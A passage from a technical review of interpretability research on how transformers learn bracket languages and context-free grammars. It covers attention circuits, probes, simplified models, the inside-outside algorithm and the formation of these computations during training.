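They conclude that the learned patterns tend to be very different, because the first two values are close to the value for random patterns. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because random patterns spread their weight over many positions, which keeps the squared differences between them small. If two heads each put all their weight for one token on a single position, and those positions are different, they differ by 2 in that token's row alone. Networks that disagree about little more than one of the 16 tokens could therefore reach a variation of 2.20. Also, half of the tokens are opening brackets, where the second layer has nothing to retrieve, so its attention there may not matter.

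Other results are harder to explain away. For networks trained on prefixes of Dyck-(2,4) strings instead of complete strings, the variation was 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without. Some of these networks attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start of the string. Another comparison used two or three bracket types and a depth cap of four or eight. Its variation was between 5.1 and 9.3 in the second layer and about 24 to 26 in the third. The random value was 3.33.

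The first layers in that comparison were nearly identical, with a variation of at most 0.23, and the first-layer attention that Wen and colleagues plotted was close to uniform. We would expect this if every network computes depth by averaging over the prefix. But it isn't strong evidence, because attention is also nearly uniform before training.

The low variation with a minimal first layer (0.24) is easier to interpret. Wen and colleagues suggest that fixing the first layer leaves training with fewer options. However, the networks they measured all received type and depth in the same format. When Wen and colleagues changed the format or the learning rate, the attention patterns changed too.

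### Training for balance

The balance condition suggests a way to improve performance on long strings. Adding matched brackets to the front of a string shouldn't change any later prediction, so Wen and colleagues penalized the network whenever it did. For a string s and a prefix p of up to D nested pairs, the penalty is the average squared difference between the network's outputs on s with and without p in front:

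penalty = E ‖T(s | p s) − T(s)‖²

The test prefixes were 400 to 500 tokens long, about 16 times the training length. Among networks with a minimal first layer and ordinary training, those that violated the balance condition more were less accurate on these prefixes. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy.

This result supports the theory, but it doesn't show that balanced attention caused the improvement. The penalty acts on the network's output, so it could also have helped by changing the feed-forward part. In networks trained on prefixes, the penalty still improved accuracy on long strings, but balance violations no longer predicted which networks did well.

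The penalty also works as a test, because an investigator can insert matched brackets into a prefix and check whether any trained network's predictions change. Unlike an attention map, this tests the whole network, and it doesn't assume any particular circuit.

### Why other networks agree on the top of the stack

The Dyck-(20,10) networks of Sharma and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues were much more alike. Both groups found stack-like attention from several starting points. In the networks of Sharma and colleagues, the top of the stack received between 98% and 99.7% of the second layer's attention, compared with 1.3% if attention had been uniform. Both groups used two layers with one head each, as did Wen and colleagues, but much else was different:

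| | Wen et al. | Sharma et al. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket types | 2 | 20 |
| Depth cap | 4 | 10 |
| Combinations of type and depth | 8 | 200 |
| Training strings | under 28 tokens | 22 to 512 tokens, 147 on average |
| Length of the network's vectors | 50 | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Position encoding | one number per position, or none | learned |
| What they measured | differences between whole attention maps | weight on the top of the stack at closing brackets |

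Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Sharma and colleagues looked only at closing brackets, where the network has to retrieve a bracket type, whereas Wen and colleagues measured every position. But the maps Wen and colleagues published clearly don't follow the top of the stack, so measurement can't explain all of the disagreement.

The rest of the explanation is conjecture, since none of these studies varied one factor at a time across the whole range. One possible factor is how hard the counters are to read. The uniform-attention solution needs a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. The eight directions for Dyck-(2,4) fit easily into a vector of length 50, but the 200 for Dyck-(20,10) can't all be perpendicular in a vector of length 64. The feed-forward part would also need a width of about 40,000 for Dyck-(20,10), compared with 64 for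 Dyck-(2,4), and the largest networks of Sharma and colleagues had 256 feed-forward units. A stack-like head delivers a single type, which is far easier to read. This difficulty can't be a strict barrier, because at most ten counters are ever active at once and a network could store them in directions that overlap slightly.

String length could also affect which circuit a model learns. With uniform attention in the standard layout, each open bracket in a string of n tokens contributes 1/n of its value, which is about 0.04 at 28 tokens and 0.002 at 512. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one bracket avoids this dilution. A model trained on short strings may therefore learn solutions that training on long strings would penalize.

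Existing evidence doesn't settle how the number of bracket types affects the circuit a network learns. When Wen and colleagues went from two types to three, variation usually increased, but it fell slightly in two-layer networks with a depth cap of eight. Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like attention with only two types, but their networks had four heads, any of which could show it. A useful experiment would train networks on strings of the same length with 2, 5, 10 or 20 types and measure the attention weight on the top of the stack in each network.

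Even with 20 types, the solution isn't unique. One of Sharma and colleagues' networks specialized its first layer instead of its second, and it can't be doing the same retrieval one layer earlier. After `( ( [ ] )`, the top of the stack is the `(` at position 1, and after `( ( [ ( )` it is the `[` at position 3. A first-layer head scores positions by token and position alone, so each of these two positions gets the same score in both cases. But the head would have to rank position 1 above position 3 in the first case and below it in the second. The network must therefore combine its layers differently, though Sharma and colleagues leave open how.

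They saw something similar in a small test with template sentences, where the network had to match a verb to its subject. In three of four networks, cutting the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, so they had to cut the link in both layers to get the same result.

A small sample of networks can easily miss exceptions like these. If one starting point in five leads to a different circuit, a sample of four networks will miss that circuit about 41% of the time, and it takes 14 networks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A claim about how transformers in general solve a language needs a sample of roughly that size.

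### Simplified models that match only on familiar strings

An explanation of a network is usually simpler than the network itself. It may, for example, keep only the few strongest directions in the activations. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such simplifications behave like the original by building them and running them. They changed only the second attention layer of their Dyck-(20,10) networks, in three ways:

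- They projected the queries and keys onto the few directions in which they varied most.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the queries and keys alone but moved all the attention to the position with the highest score.

The first two methods depend on data, and Friedman and colleagues fitted them on 1,000 training strings. They then compared the simplified and original networks on new strings. Some of these had the same sequence of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. Others had new sequences or were nested more deeply than any training string.

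With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar sequences. On new sequences, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Someone who had compared the two only on familiar sequences would have trusted the simplified network and wrongly concluded from it that the original couldn't generalize.

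The errors suggest why. When the original network failed on moderately deep brackets, it often attended to a depth two levels too high or too low. A strong direction in its queries and keys separates odd depths from even ones, so brackets two levels apart look similar. A simplification that keeps this direction but loses finer distinctions can still find the right bracket in easy strings. The simplification with eight directions reproduced many of the original's errors at familiar depths but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

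Moving all the attention to one position had the opposite effect. This version matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where its accuracy was slightly higher than the original's, which was about 75%. On these strings, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest weight but also attended to others, which made the prediction wrong. "This head attends to the top of the stack" would describe the network well on ordinary strings, but a reader relying on that description would overestimate the network's accuracy on deep ones.

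The familiar strings were also shorter, at most 30 tokens, so part of the gap may exist because the unfamiliar strings were harder, rather than because they were new. But similar gaps appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of these networks agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the network had to copy a name from earlier in the code. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other clues in human-written code may help predict the bracket.

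Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a related problem in five families of language models. They studied the latents, or features, of sparse autoencoders and of transcoders, which use the same kind of features to imitate a model's feed-forward steps. Replacing a single word with a synonym often changed which features were most active. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the 20 strongest features before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. This doesn't prove that the features misdescribe the model, because the model's computation may have changed too. In GPT-2, the smallest rewordings changed the predicted next token 21% of the time.

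Researchers can separate these cases in a formal language because they know which changes to a string should not affect the answer. They can insert a matched pair of brackets or change the type of an existing matched pair, then check the original network and the simplified version separately.

### Asking whether two networks work the same way

If many circuits solve the same language, a researcher may want to know which networks use the same algorithm before trying to explain each one. Two networks can implement one algorithm with different weights, so different attention maps don't show that their algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require naming the algorithm. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

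The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, measuring resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variants.

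Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting network with a counting network scored 0.01. The score can therefore also detect partial similarity between two networks.

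Sun and Toneva also applied their method to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, they needed the known circuits to decide which parts they could change, so the method doesn't yet replace the search for circuits.

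Wen and colleagues' networks would be a good next case. A low score between the networks that attend to the current position and the ones that attend to the start would suggest that they run different algorithms, while a high score would suggest that they differ less than their attention maps suggest. Researchers could then make claims about a class of circuits, such as "these networks all keep counters for each depth", without implying that every network uses the same head or layer.

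### Explaining one network

Researchers can still explain a particular network, and Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that aims at a circuit-level understanding of one model. When Sharma and colleagues cut the link to the top of the stack, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that those networks need that link. This holds even though another network has uniform attention. But because other solutions exist, researchers can't infer a network's algorithm from the language alone, from a construction on paper, or from a different network that performs equally well.

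This reply is convincing for claims about what a network depends on. It is less so for the claim that a researcher has found "the" circuit, because even a single network can contain several. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network combines six components using "exclusive or", written ⊕, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

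x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

The first component alone gives the right output for every input. The second and fourth together also do, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works. The first three components also work together. Removing any one of them makes the output wrong, but removing both the second and third keeps it right. A search that removes one component at a time could therefore stop at all three and report a circuit three times as large as necessary.

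Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish several meanings of "minimal", from a circuit with at least one indispensable component to the smallest circuit that works. They also use neural network verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just at sampled points. On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close throughout the region. The circuits found with verification all did, and they were only slightly larger. Verification was slow even though the networks were small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, one of the four datasets, it raised the average search time from under a second to about 50 minutes. For bracket languages, a comparable guarantee would have to cover every string up to some length.

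## Checking for dynamic programming in models trained on ambiguous grammars

In a bracket language, every legal prefix leaves exactly one stack. In an ambiguous grammar, a prefix can have several analyses that predict different next tokens. One of the grammars that Allen-Zhu and Li wrote shows this within four tokens. Its tokens are 1, 2 and 3, and the higher numbers are nonterminals. The rules include 12 → 9 8, 10 → 8 9 9, 8 → 1 2, 9 → 1 2 1, 9 → 1 1 and 9 → 3 3. Suppose that a phrase is equally likely to be a 10 or a 12 and begins with `1 2 1 1`. Only two analyses fit:

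| Rule for the whole phrase | Analysis of `1 2 1 1` | Next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 → 9 8 | `1 2 1` is a 9, and the last `1` begins an 8 | 2 |
| 10 → 8 9 9 | `1 2` is an 8, and `1 1` is a 9 | 1 or 3, to begin another 9 |

Each of these nonterminals has three equally likely rules, and each analysis applies three rules, so the two analyses have the same probability. Two of the three rules for 9 begin with a 1. The next token is therefore 2 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 1/6. A machine with a single stack would have to follow one analysis, which would be the wrong one half the time.

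Keeping a separate stack for every analysis soon becomes impractical, because the number of analyses can grow exponentially with the length of the string. The string of ten a's, for example, has 4,862 trees but only 55 spans, or unbroken stretches of tokens. Dynamic programming works out the result for each span once, stores it in a table called a chart, and reuses it in every tree that contains the span.

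### The inside and outside recursions

The inside-outside algorithm fills the chart with two numbers for each nonterminal and span. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that nonterminal A generates exactly the tokens from i to j. If every rule produces either one token or two nonterminals, then

α(A, i, i) = P(A → wᵢ)

α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) α(B, i, k) α(C, k + 1, j)

where wᵢ is token i and the sum covers all rules for A and all split points k from i to j − 1. The algorithm starts with single tokens and works up to the whole string.

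The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of generating everything else in the string, with A standing in for tokens i to j. It is 1 for the root symbol over the whole string. From there the algorithm works down to shorter spans:

β(A, i, j) = Σ P(B → A C) α(C, j + 1, k) β(B, i, k) + Σ P(B → C A) α(C, k, i − 1) β(B, k, j)

The first sum covers the cases where A is the left part of a larger phrase B, and the second covers the cases where A is the right part. The product αβ is the probability of generating the string with a tree that has A over this span. Dividing this product by the string's total probability gives the marginal, the probability that the phrase is in the tree, given the string.

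Take again the string `a a a`, with S → S S at probability 0.4 and S → a at 0.6:

| Span | Inside | Outside | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any single token | 0.6 | 0.1152 | 1 |
| First two or last two tokens | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Whole string | 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912 | 1 | 1 |

The whole string has two split points, one for each of its two trees. The first token's outside probability is also a sum of two terms. The token can be the left child of the phrase covering the first two tokens, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.0576, or the left child of the whole string, which gives 0.4 × 0.144 × 1 = 0.0576. The marginal for the first two tokens is 0.144 × 0.24 / 0.06912 = 0.5, because that phrase occurs in one of two equally likely trees.

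### Why the algorithm is optimal for masked words

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied masked language models such as BERT, which see a whole sentence with some words hidden and predict the hidden ones. They proved that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible loss on this task if a PCFG generated the sentences. The reason is that the outside probability of a single position doesn't depend on the word there. If only word i is hidden, the probability that it is w is proportional to

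Σ β(A, i, i) P(A → w)

where the sum covers all nonterminals A. These are the exact conditional probabilities, and no predictor can have a lower average loss than they do.

The theorem covers only which function a network computes, so low loss can't show that the network uses the inside-outside algorithm to compute it. The theorem also doesn't cover GPT-style models, whose predictions depend only on the prefix. In the example above, if `1 2 1 1` and one hidden token make up the complete phrase, the hidden token must be 2, because the analysis 8 9 9 needs at least six tokens. A model that reads from left to right has no information about where the phrase ends, so it has to give 2 a probability of only 1/2.

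### A transformer that runs the algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also showed how to build a transformer that carries out the recursions. The vector at each position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that begin or end there. To compute α(A, i, j), position i attends to position j. The recursion multiplies values for spans that begin at i by values for spans that end at j, weights the products by the rule probabilities and adds them up. The product of a query and a key can have this form, so a single attention score can sum over all split points. The construction replaces softmax with a function that only sets negative scores to zero, because softmax would rescale the scores and lose the probabilities.

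The first half of the layers computes inside probabilities, one span length at a time, and the second half computes outside probabilities from long spans to short ones. On `a a a`, successive layers would produce 0.144, 0.06912, 0.24 and 0.1152. For sentences of up to n words, the smaller of the two exact constructions needs 2n − 1 layers, one head per nonterminal in each layer, and vectors of length 2n times the number of nonterminals, plus one.

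This construction is far too large to describe a real model of English. The grammar, taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-drawn parse trees, has 1,600 nonterminals. For an average sentence of 25 words, the network would need 1,600 heads per layer, vectors of length 80,000 and about 50 layers. BERT has 12 heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and 12 layers.

They therefore looked for an approximation. They kept only the most frequent phrase symbols, along with 45 symbols that produce single words, and then compressed the phrase symbols' probabilities into a smaller number of weighted combinations. Each combination needs one head. To score the results, they compared the predicted phrases with the hand-drawn ones, using an F1 score that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found:

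| Version of the algorithm | Sentence F1 | Perplexity on one hidden word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 78.77 | 50.80 |
| 40 phrase symbols | 75.43 | 54.09 |
| 20 phrase symbols | 71.91 | 55.16 |
| 20 phrase symbols in 15 combinations | 71.33 | 55.52 |
| 20 phrase symbols in 10 combinations | 65.31 | 57.05 |
| 10 phrase symbols | 60.32 | 59.57 |

A rule that always branches to the right scores below 40. With 15 heads per layer, the approximation is close to BERT's head count and loses fairly little accuracy. These scores are for the algorithm itself, not for a network that learned it. The approximation still needs 2n + 1 layers, or 51 for a sentence of 25 words, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to bring this close to BERT's 12. If a trained 12-layer network parses such sentences, it must schedule the computation differently.

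### Probing the masked models

Zhao and colleagues trained six networks of the RoBERTa type, a variant of BERT, on 10 million sentences generated from the English grammar. In natural text, a probe could rely on word meanings for clues about sentence structure, but in the generated sentences the only such clues come from the grammar's rules.

One set of probes predicted how deep in the tree neighbouring words join, which is enough to reconstruct a tree. Another set took the last-layer vectors at the two ends of a span and predicted the span's marginal, using the nonterminal with the highest value. The table gives results for small neural-network probes on four of the six networks. The tree scores are for generated sentences, and the correlations are for Treebank sentences:

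| Network | Perplexity | Tree F1 | Correlation, 2-word spans | Correlation, 10-word spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 layers, 12 heads | 106.68 | 73.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 3 layers, 12 heads | 105.79 | 72.62 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 layer, 12 heads | 110.57 | 64.80 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 12 layers, 3 heads | 117.39 | 62.55 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The exact algorithm has a tree F1 of 81.61 on the same generated sentences, so the probes on the best network recover much of the structure. Zhao and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that masked training favours approximate inside-outside computation.

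As a first control, they gave the tree probe the network's input vectors instead of vectors from later layers, and F1 stayed below 41 for every network. As a second, they trained probes on random labels, with one arbitrary label for each word. On the last layer of the 12-layer, 12-head network, a linear probe predicted relative depth with 79.9% accuracy and the random labels with 60.8%. A neural probe reached 77.6% and 68.7%, so part of its success may come from its own ability to fit the data.

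The input-vector control is weaker than it looks, because it gives the probe only one word and the end-of-sentence token. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues gave a neural probe the input vectors of three neighbouring words, and it reached an F1 of 62.67 without using the trained layers. A single attention layer could supply the same information by copying each word's neighbours. The one-layer network scores about 2 points above the three-word baseline, and the 12-layer network about 11. F1 also favours short phrases because there are so many of them.

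The one-layer network also complicates the interpretation of the span probabilities. The construction needs a separate layer for each span length, so a one-layer network can't use it for ten-word spans. Yet a probe on that network still predicts the marginals of those spans with a correlation of 0.68. Most of the 0.77 correlation for the 12-layer network could therefore reflect simpler clues, such as which words tend to begin and end phrases.

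The result also depends on the choice of correlation. Zhao and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which gives most weight to the few spans with high marginals. Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.43 for ten-word spans in the 12-layer network. They explain that most spans have marginals near zero, and the order of these small values is very hard to predict. This is a good reason not to treat the low correlation as a failure to find likely phrases. But inside-outside also computes the small values, and the probe gives little evidence that the network does.

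### Grammars that need the whole string

Allen-Zhu and Li considered the English grammar too easy for this purpose. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and neighbouring tokens often reveal the structure. A GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters can learn it to good accuracy. So they designed a family of grammars called cfg3, with seven levels of symbols from the root down to the tokens. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so six rounds of replacement give at most 3⁶ = 729 tokens.

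In the five hardest grammars, each level below the root has only three symbols, so the same short sequences occur inside many different phrases, as in the `1 2 1 1` example. That example comes from cfg3f, the hardest of the five, where half of the strings have more than 247 tokens.

They trained networks with the GPT-2-small design (12 layers, 12 heads per layer and, in this version, 86 million parameters) on about 4.9 billion tokens. They always used new strings, so memorizing strings could not explain the results. Several variants changed how attention works. One used the relative distance between tokens as well as their content, and another used relative distance alone. A third used attention patterns fixed in advance, with the eight heads in each layer averaging the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens.

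A linear probe on the last layer then predicted, for each token, which nonterminal lay above it at every level. Level 6 is directly above the tokens, and level 2 is directly below the root. These are the results for cfg3f, along with the divergence from the true next-token probabilities:

| Network | Divergence | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
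| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 100% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.9% |
| Content and relative distance | 0.00043 | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Relative distance only | 0.00093 | 100% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, a masked model | – | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Random weights | – | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

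The trained networks clearly beat the random one, so training made the nonterminals easier to read. Among the trained networks, the masked model did best at levels 4 and 5 but worst near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually guess a hidden token from about 20 nearby ones without working out the larger phrases. So training on masked prediction doesn't necessarily produce the whole inside-outside algorithm, even though that algorithm is optimal for the task.

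Because this probe can combine vectors from all positions, including later ones, its success doesn't show what the network had computed when it made a given prediction. A stricter version used only the vector at the last token of a phrase, or at that token and its immediate neighbours. It still recovered the phrase's nonterminal almost perfectly, which is better evidence that the network identifies a phrase where the phrase ends.

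A similar probe predicted where phrases end, but its scores near the root are uninformative because endings there are so rare that always answering "no" is nearly always right. In cfg3f, the probe was right about level-2 endings 99.7% of the time in the standard GPT-2 and 99.4% of the time in the random network.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

Dynamic programming also has to combine the phrases it has found. In `1 2 1 1 2`, the 9 ends at token 3 and the 8 at token 5. If the network stores each phrase at its last token, position 5 must read position 3 to find that the two phrases form a 12. To predict what comes next, the network similarly has to look back to where the current phrase began to see which larger phrases are possible there. In both cases, the position where a phrase ends has to attend to the nearest earlier position where a phrase ends, whether the two phrases are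 at the same level or different levels.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in the trained networks. Attention depended strongly on distance alone, so they subtracted the average attention for each distance from every attention weight:

b(j → i) = a(j → i) − average of a over all pairs that are j − i tokens apart

The remaining attention was strongest when both tokens ended phrases, and it fell off if either token was even one position away from an ending. It was also stronger to the nearest phrase ending than to earlier ones. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that these networks largely imitate dynamic programming. In their account, the probes show what the network stores, and the attention shows how the network combines it. They add that it is nearly impossible to find out which version of the algorithm a network uses, because the same results can be computed in exponentially many orders.

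All of this evidence is correlational. In their main experiments, neither Allen-Zhu and Li nor Zhao and colleagues report changing an activation or an attention link in a trained network to see how this affects its predictions. Subtracting the average for each distance removes one alternative explanation, but others remain. For example, a head might attend to token sequences that often end phrases without any later step using what it retrieves. The obvious test is to cut the links between phrase endings and see whether predictions worsen more than when other links of equal weight are cut.

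The networks with restricted attention are the closest thing to an intervention. The one with fixed uniform attention can't attend selectively to phrase endings, because its attention weights are the same for every string. Yet it came closer to the true distribution on cfg3f than the standard GPT-2 did, with a divergence of 0.00112 against 0.00455, and nonterminals were as easy to read from it as from the best network. So a network can learn this grammar well without learned attention between phrase endings, much as networks with uniform attention can solve bracket languages.

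However, the uniform network differs from the standard GPT-2 in several ways. Its vectors are longer (1,024 numbers instead of 768), and the standard network is at a disadvantage because it encodes absolute positions. The two networks that use relative distance are easier to compare. Between them, adding content to the attention lowered the divergence from 0.00093 to 0.00043, so it seems to help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so small differences are unreliable.

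These results make attention between phrase endings weak evidence for dynamic programming, because the uniform network does about as well without it. The other networks may still depend on that attention. The results also do not rule out dynamic programming in the uniform network, whose feed-forward steps might extract the same information from averages.

The probe scores also don't explain why the uniform network's divergence is more than twice that of the best network. Linear probes identify the correct nonterminal with almost identical accuracy in both. The difference could instead lie in how accurately each network weighs competing analyses, which the probes did not measure.

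### A full chart or a summary of it

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes test only for phrases in the tree that generated the string, which they call the "backbone" of the chart. A network could do well on these probes by tracking a single best analysis and occasionally correcting it. Dynamic programming, by contrast, stores results for competing analyses and combines them.

A network that reads from left to right could keep track of possible parses in at least three ways. It could store only the most likely parse, a summary of all the parses that the prefix still allows, with their weights, or a full chart with an entry for every span that matches some nonterminal, including spans that can't be part of any complete tree.

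Competing analyses make it possible to test whether the network keeps weights. After `1 2 1 1`, suppose that an investigator finds where the network stores the weight of `1 2 1` as a 9 and halves it. The analysis 9 8 should then have a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the next-token probabilities should change accordingly:

| Next token | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
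| 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/9 |

If the network keeps only the most likely analysis, it has no such weight to halve, and changing its stored phrase would probably make it switch from one analysis to the other. A gradual shift in the predicted proportions would be strong evidence that the network combines weighted analyses.

Telling a weighted summary from a full chart requires phrases that fit the grammar locally but that earlier tokens have ruled out. In a string that begins with `3 1 1`, the two 1s match the rule 9 → 1 1, but they can't form a phrase because that would leave the 3 on its own, and every phrase has at least two tokens. A full chart still gives this span an inside probability of 1/3, while a summary of the surviving analyses need not include it. A probe for such phrases would need a strict baseline, because any network that records its last two tokens also contains enough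 information to identify `1 1`.

Limited storage gives some reason to expect the network to keep a summary of the chart rather than the full chart. In cfg3f, phrases at level 6 have 2 or 3 tokens, those at level 5 have 4 to 9, and the range widens to between 32 and 243 at level 2. Levels 2 to 6 allow 306 combinations of level and length, and each level has three symbols, so a full chart could need up to 918 entries for the phrases that end at a single late position. The network's vectors have 768 numbers. This doesn't prove that the network keeps a summary, since most entries are zero and the network could spread the chart across layers. But accurate probes for a single tree aren't enough to show that a network stores the full chart.

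Zhao and colleagues' span probabilities come closer to this kind of test because they cover spans outside the most likely tree. The low rank correlation for ten-word spans suggests that unlikely phrases are hard to read from the network. One would expect this if the network stores only a summary, but also if the probe is too weak.

### What recent theory adds

A trained 12-layer network can't parse cfg3 strings using one layer per span length, because a 729-token string would need 1,457 layers. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe faster ways to parse, which add to the algorithms the network might be using.

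The network of Jerad and colleagues recognizes any context-free language by repeating some of its layers about log n times for a string of n tokens. It divides the parse tree into smaller pieces rather than building phrases from short to long. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most about half the original size. The algorithm tries every possible position for this node in parallel, then checks whether the phrase below the node fits the grammar and whether the rest of the tree fits with a gap in that place. Because the pieces shrink so quickly, a string of 729 tokens needs about 22 steps, whereas building up from single tokens would take 728.

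The general method needs on the order of n⁶ blank tokens because of phrases with gaps. There are about n⁴ such phrases, because each has two outer and two inner ends, and each can split in about n² ways. For a sentence of 25 words, n⁶ is about 244 million, while the n³ for unambiguous grammars is about 16,000.

A trained network that used this method would store phrases with gaps, which neither probing study tested for. A network could also still be using dynamic programming even if probes didn't find short phrases in early layers and long ones in later layers.

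The theorem doesn't show that any existing network parses this way. It concerns networks with repeated layers and blank tokens, which the networks in the probing studies lack, and it covers a yes-or-no decision instead of next-token probabilities. In their experiments, Jerad and colleagues used only languages with unambiguous grammars and measured only accuracy, so the experiments don't test whether training finds the general method.

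*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers grammars closer to cfg3. These have no recursion, and every path from the root to a token has the same length d. The paper's network has d transformer layers followed by 5d + 7 extra feed-forward layers. In each transformer layer, attention gathers the parts of a phrase and the feed-forward step looks up which nonterminal they form. The extra layers then work down from the root to find which tokens may come next. The number of layers depends on the depth of the grammar, not the length of the string. A seven-level grammar has d = 6, so 6 transformer layers and 37 feed-forward layers would be enough.

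This schedule fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that nonterminals near the root become readable only in later layers. Attention in the construction depends only on position, which also agrees with their result that networks can learn cfg3f without content-based attention. Nandakumar and colleagues present their theorem as a framework for those experiments.

However, the theorem requires all rules for a given nonterminal to have the same length, and cfg3f breaks this condition with 9 → 1 2 1 and 9 → 3 3. Splitting each such symbol into a two-part and a three-part version could get around this, but the construction also needs a separate attention head for every possible tree shape. If every symbol could expand into either two or three parts, there would be 2 shapes for one round of replacement, 12 for two, 1,872 for three and about 6.6 billion for four. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks handle six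 rounds with 8 or 12 heads per layer, so they can't be using this construction as it stands.

The theorem also requires only that illegal tokens receive almost no probability. After `1 2 1 1`, a network could satisfy it by giving each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3, although the correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Dynamic programming over weighted alternatives would have to produce the correct probabilities. Nandakumar and colleagues suggest using automated circuit-finding methods to check whether trained networks contain similar structures.

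## How the parsing computation forms during training

Probing a finished network can show that many variables can be read from its activations, but not which parts of its performance each one made possible. Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, can help show this. Suppose a predictor that ignores a hidden phrase can't get its loss below 0.69, while one that uses the phrase can reach 0.35. If a network stays near 0.69 for thousands of training steps and improves only when a probe starts to find the phrase, using the phrase probably made the improvement possible.

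To use checkpoints this way, researchers have to know the plateaus in advance, which are hard to calculate for a hand-written grammar like cfg3. Some physicists therefore draw the rules at random, because the average behaviour of random grammars follows fairly simple formulas.

### Grammars with random rules

The simplest such family is the Random Hierarchy Model, which *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) used to study how performance grows with training data. Every tree has the same shape, with L levels of rules, and each rule replaces a symbol with s symbols from the next level down. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely rules. The right-hand sides are chosen at random, but no two symbols share one, so a complete phrase has only one possible parent. A fraction f = m / v^(s−1) of the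 possible right-hand sides is legal.

For any single grammar, belief propagation, a simpler form of the inside-outside algorithm for trees of known shape, gives the exact probability of every token and hidden symbol. Researchers can therefore calculate the lowest possible loss for a predictor that uses only the last two, four or eight tokens. They can also average over all grammars with the same settings. When v and m are large, the typical squared correlation between two tokens shrinks by a factor of m for every link that separates them in the tree.

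A learner can use a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise in the training data. Distant phrases are correlated more weakly with the last token, so they take more data to discover. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the number of training strings needed for stage ℓ as

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

For a grammar with 24 symbols per level, six rules per symbol and two parts per rule, the calculated number of strings is about 6,900 for the first stage, 249,000 for the second and 9 million for the third. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on such grammars, the loss dropped from one calculated plateau to the next.

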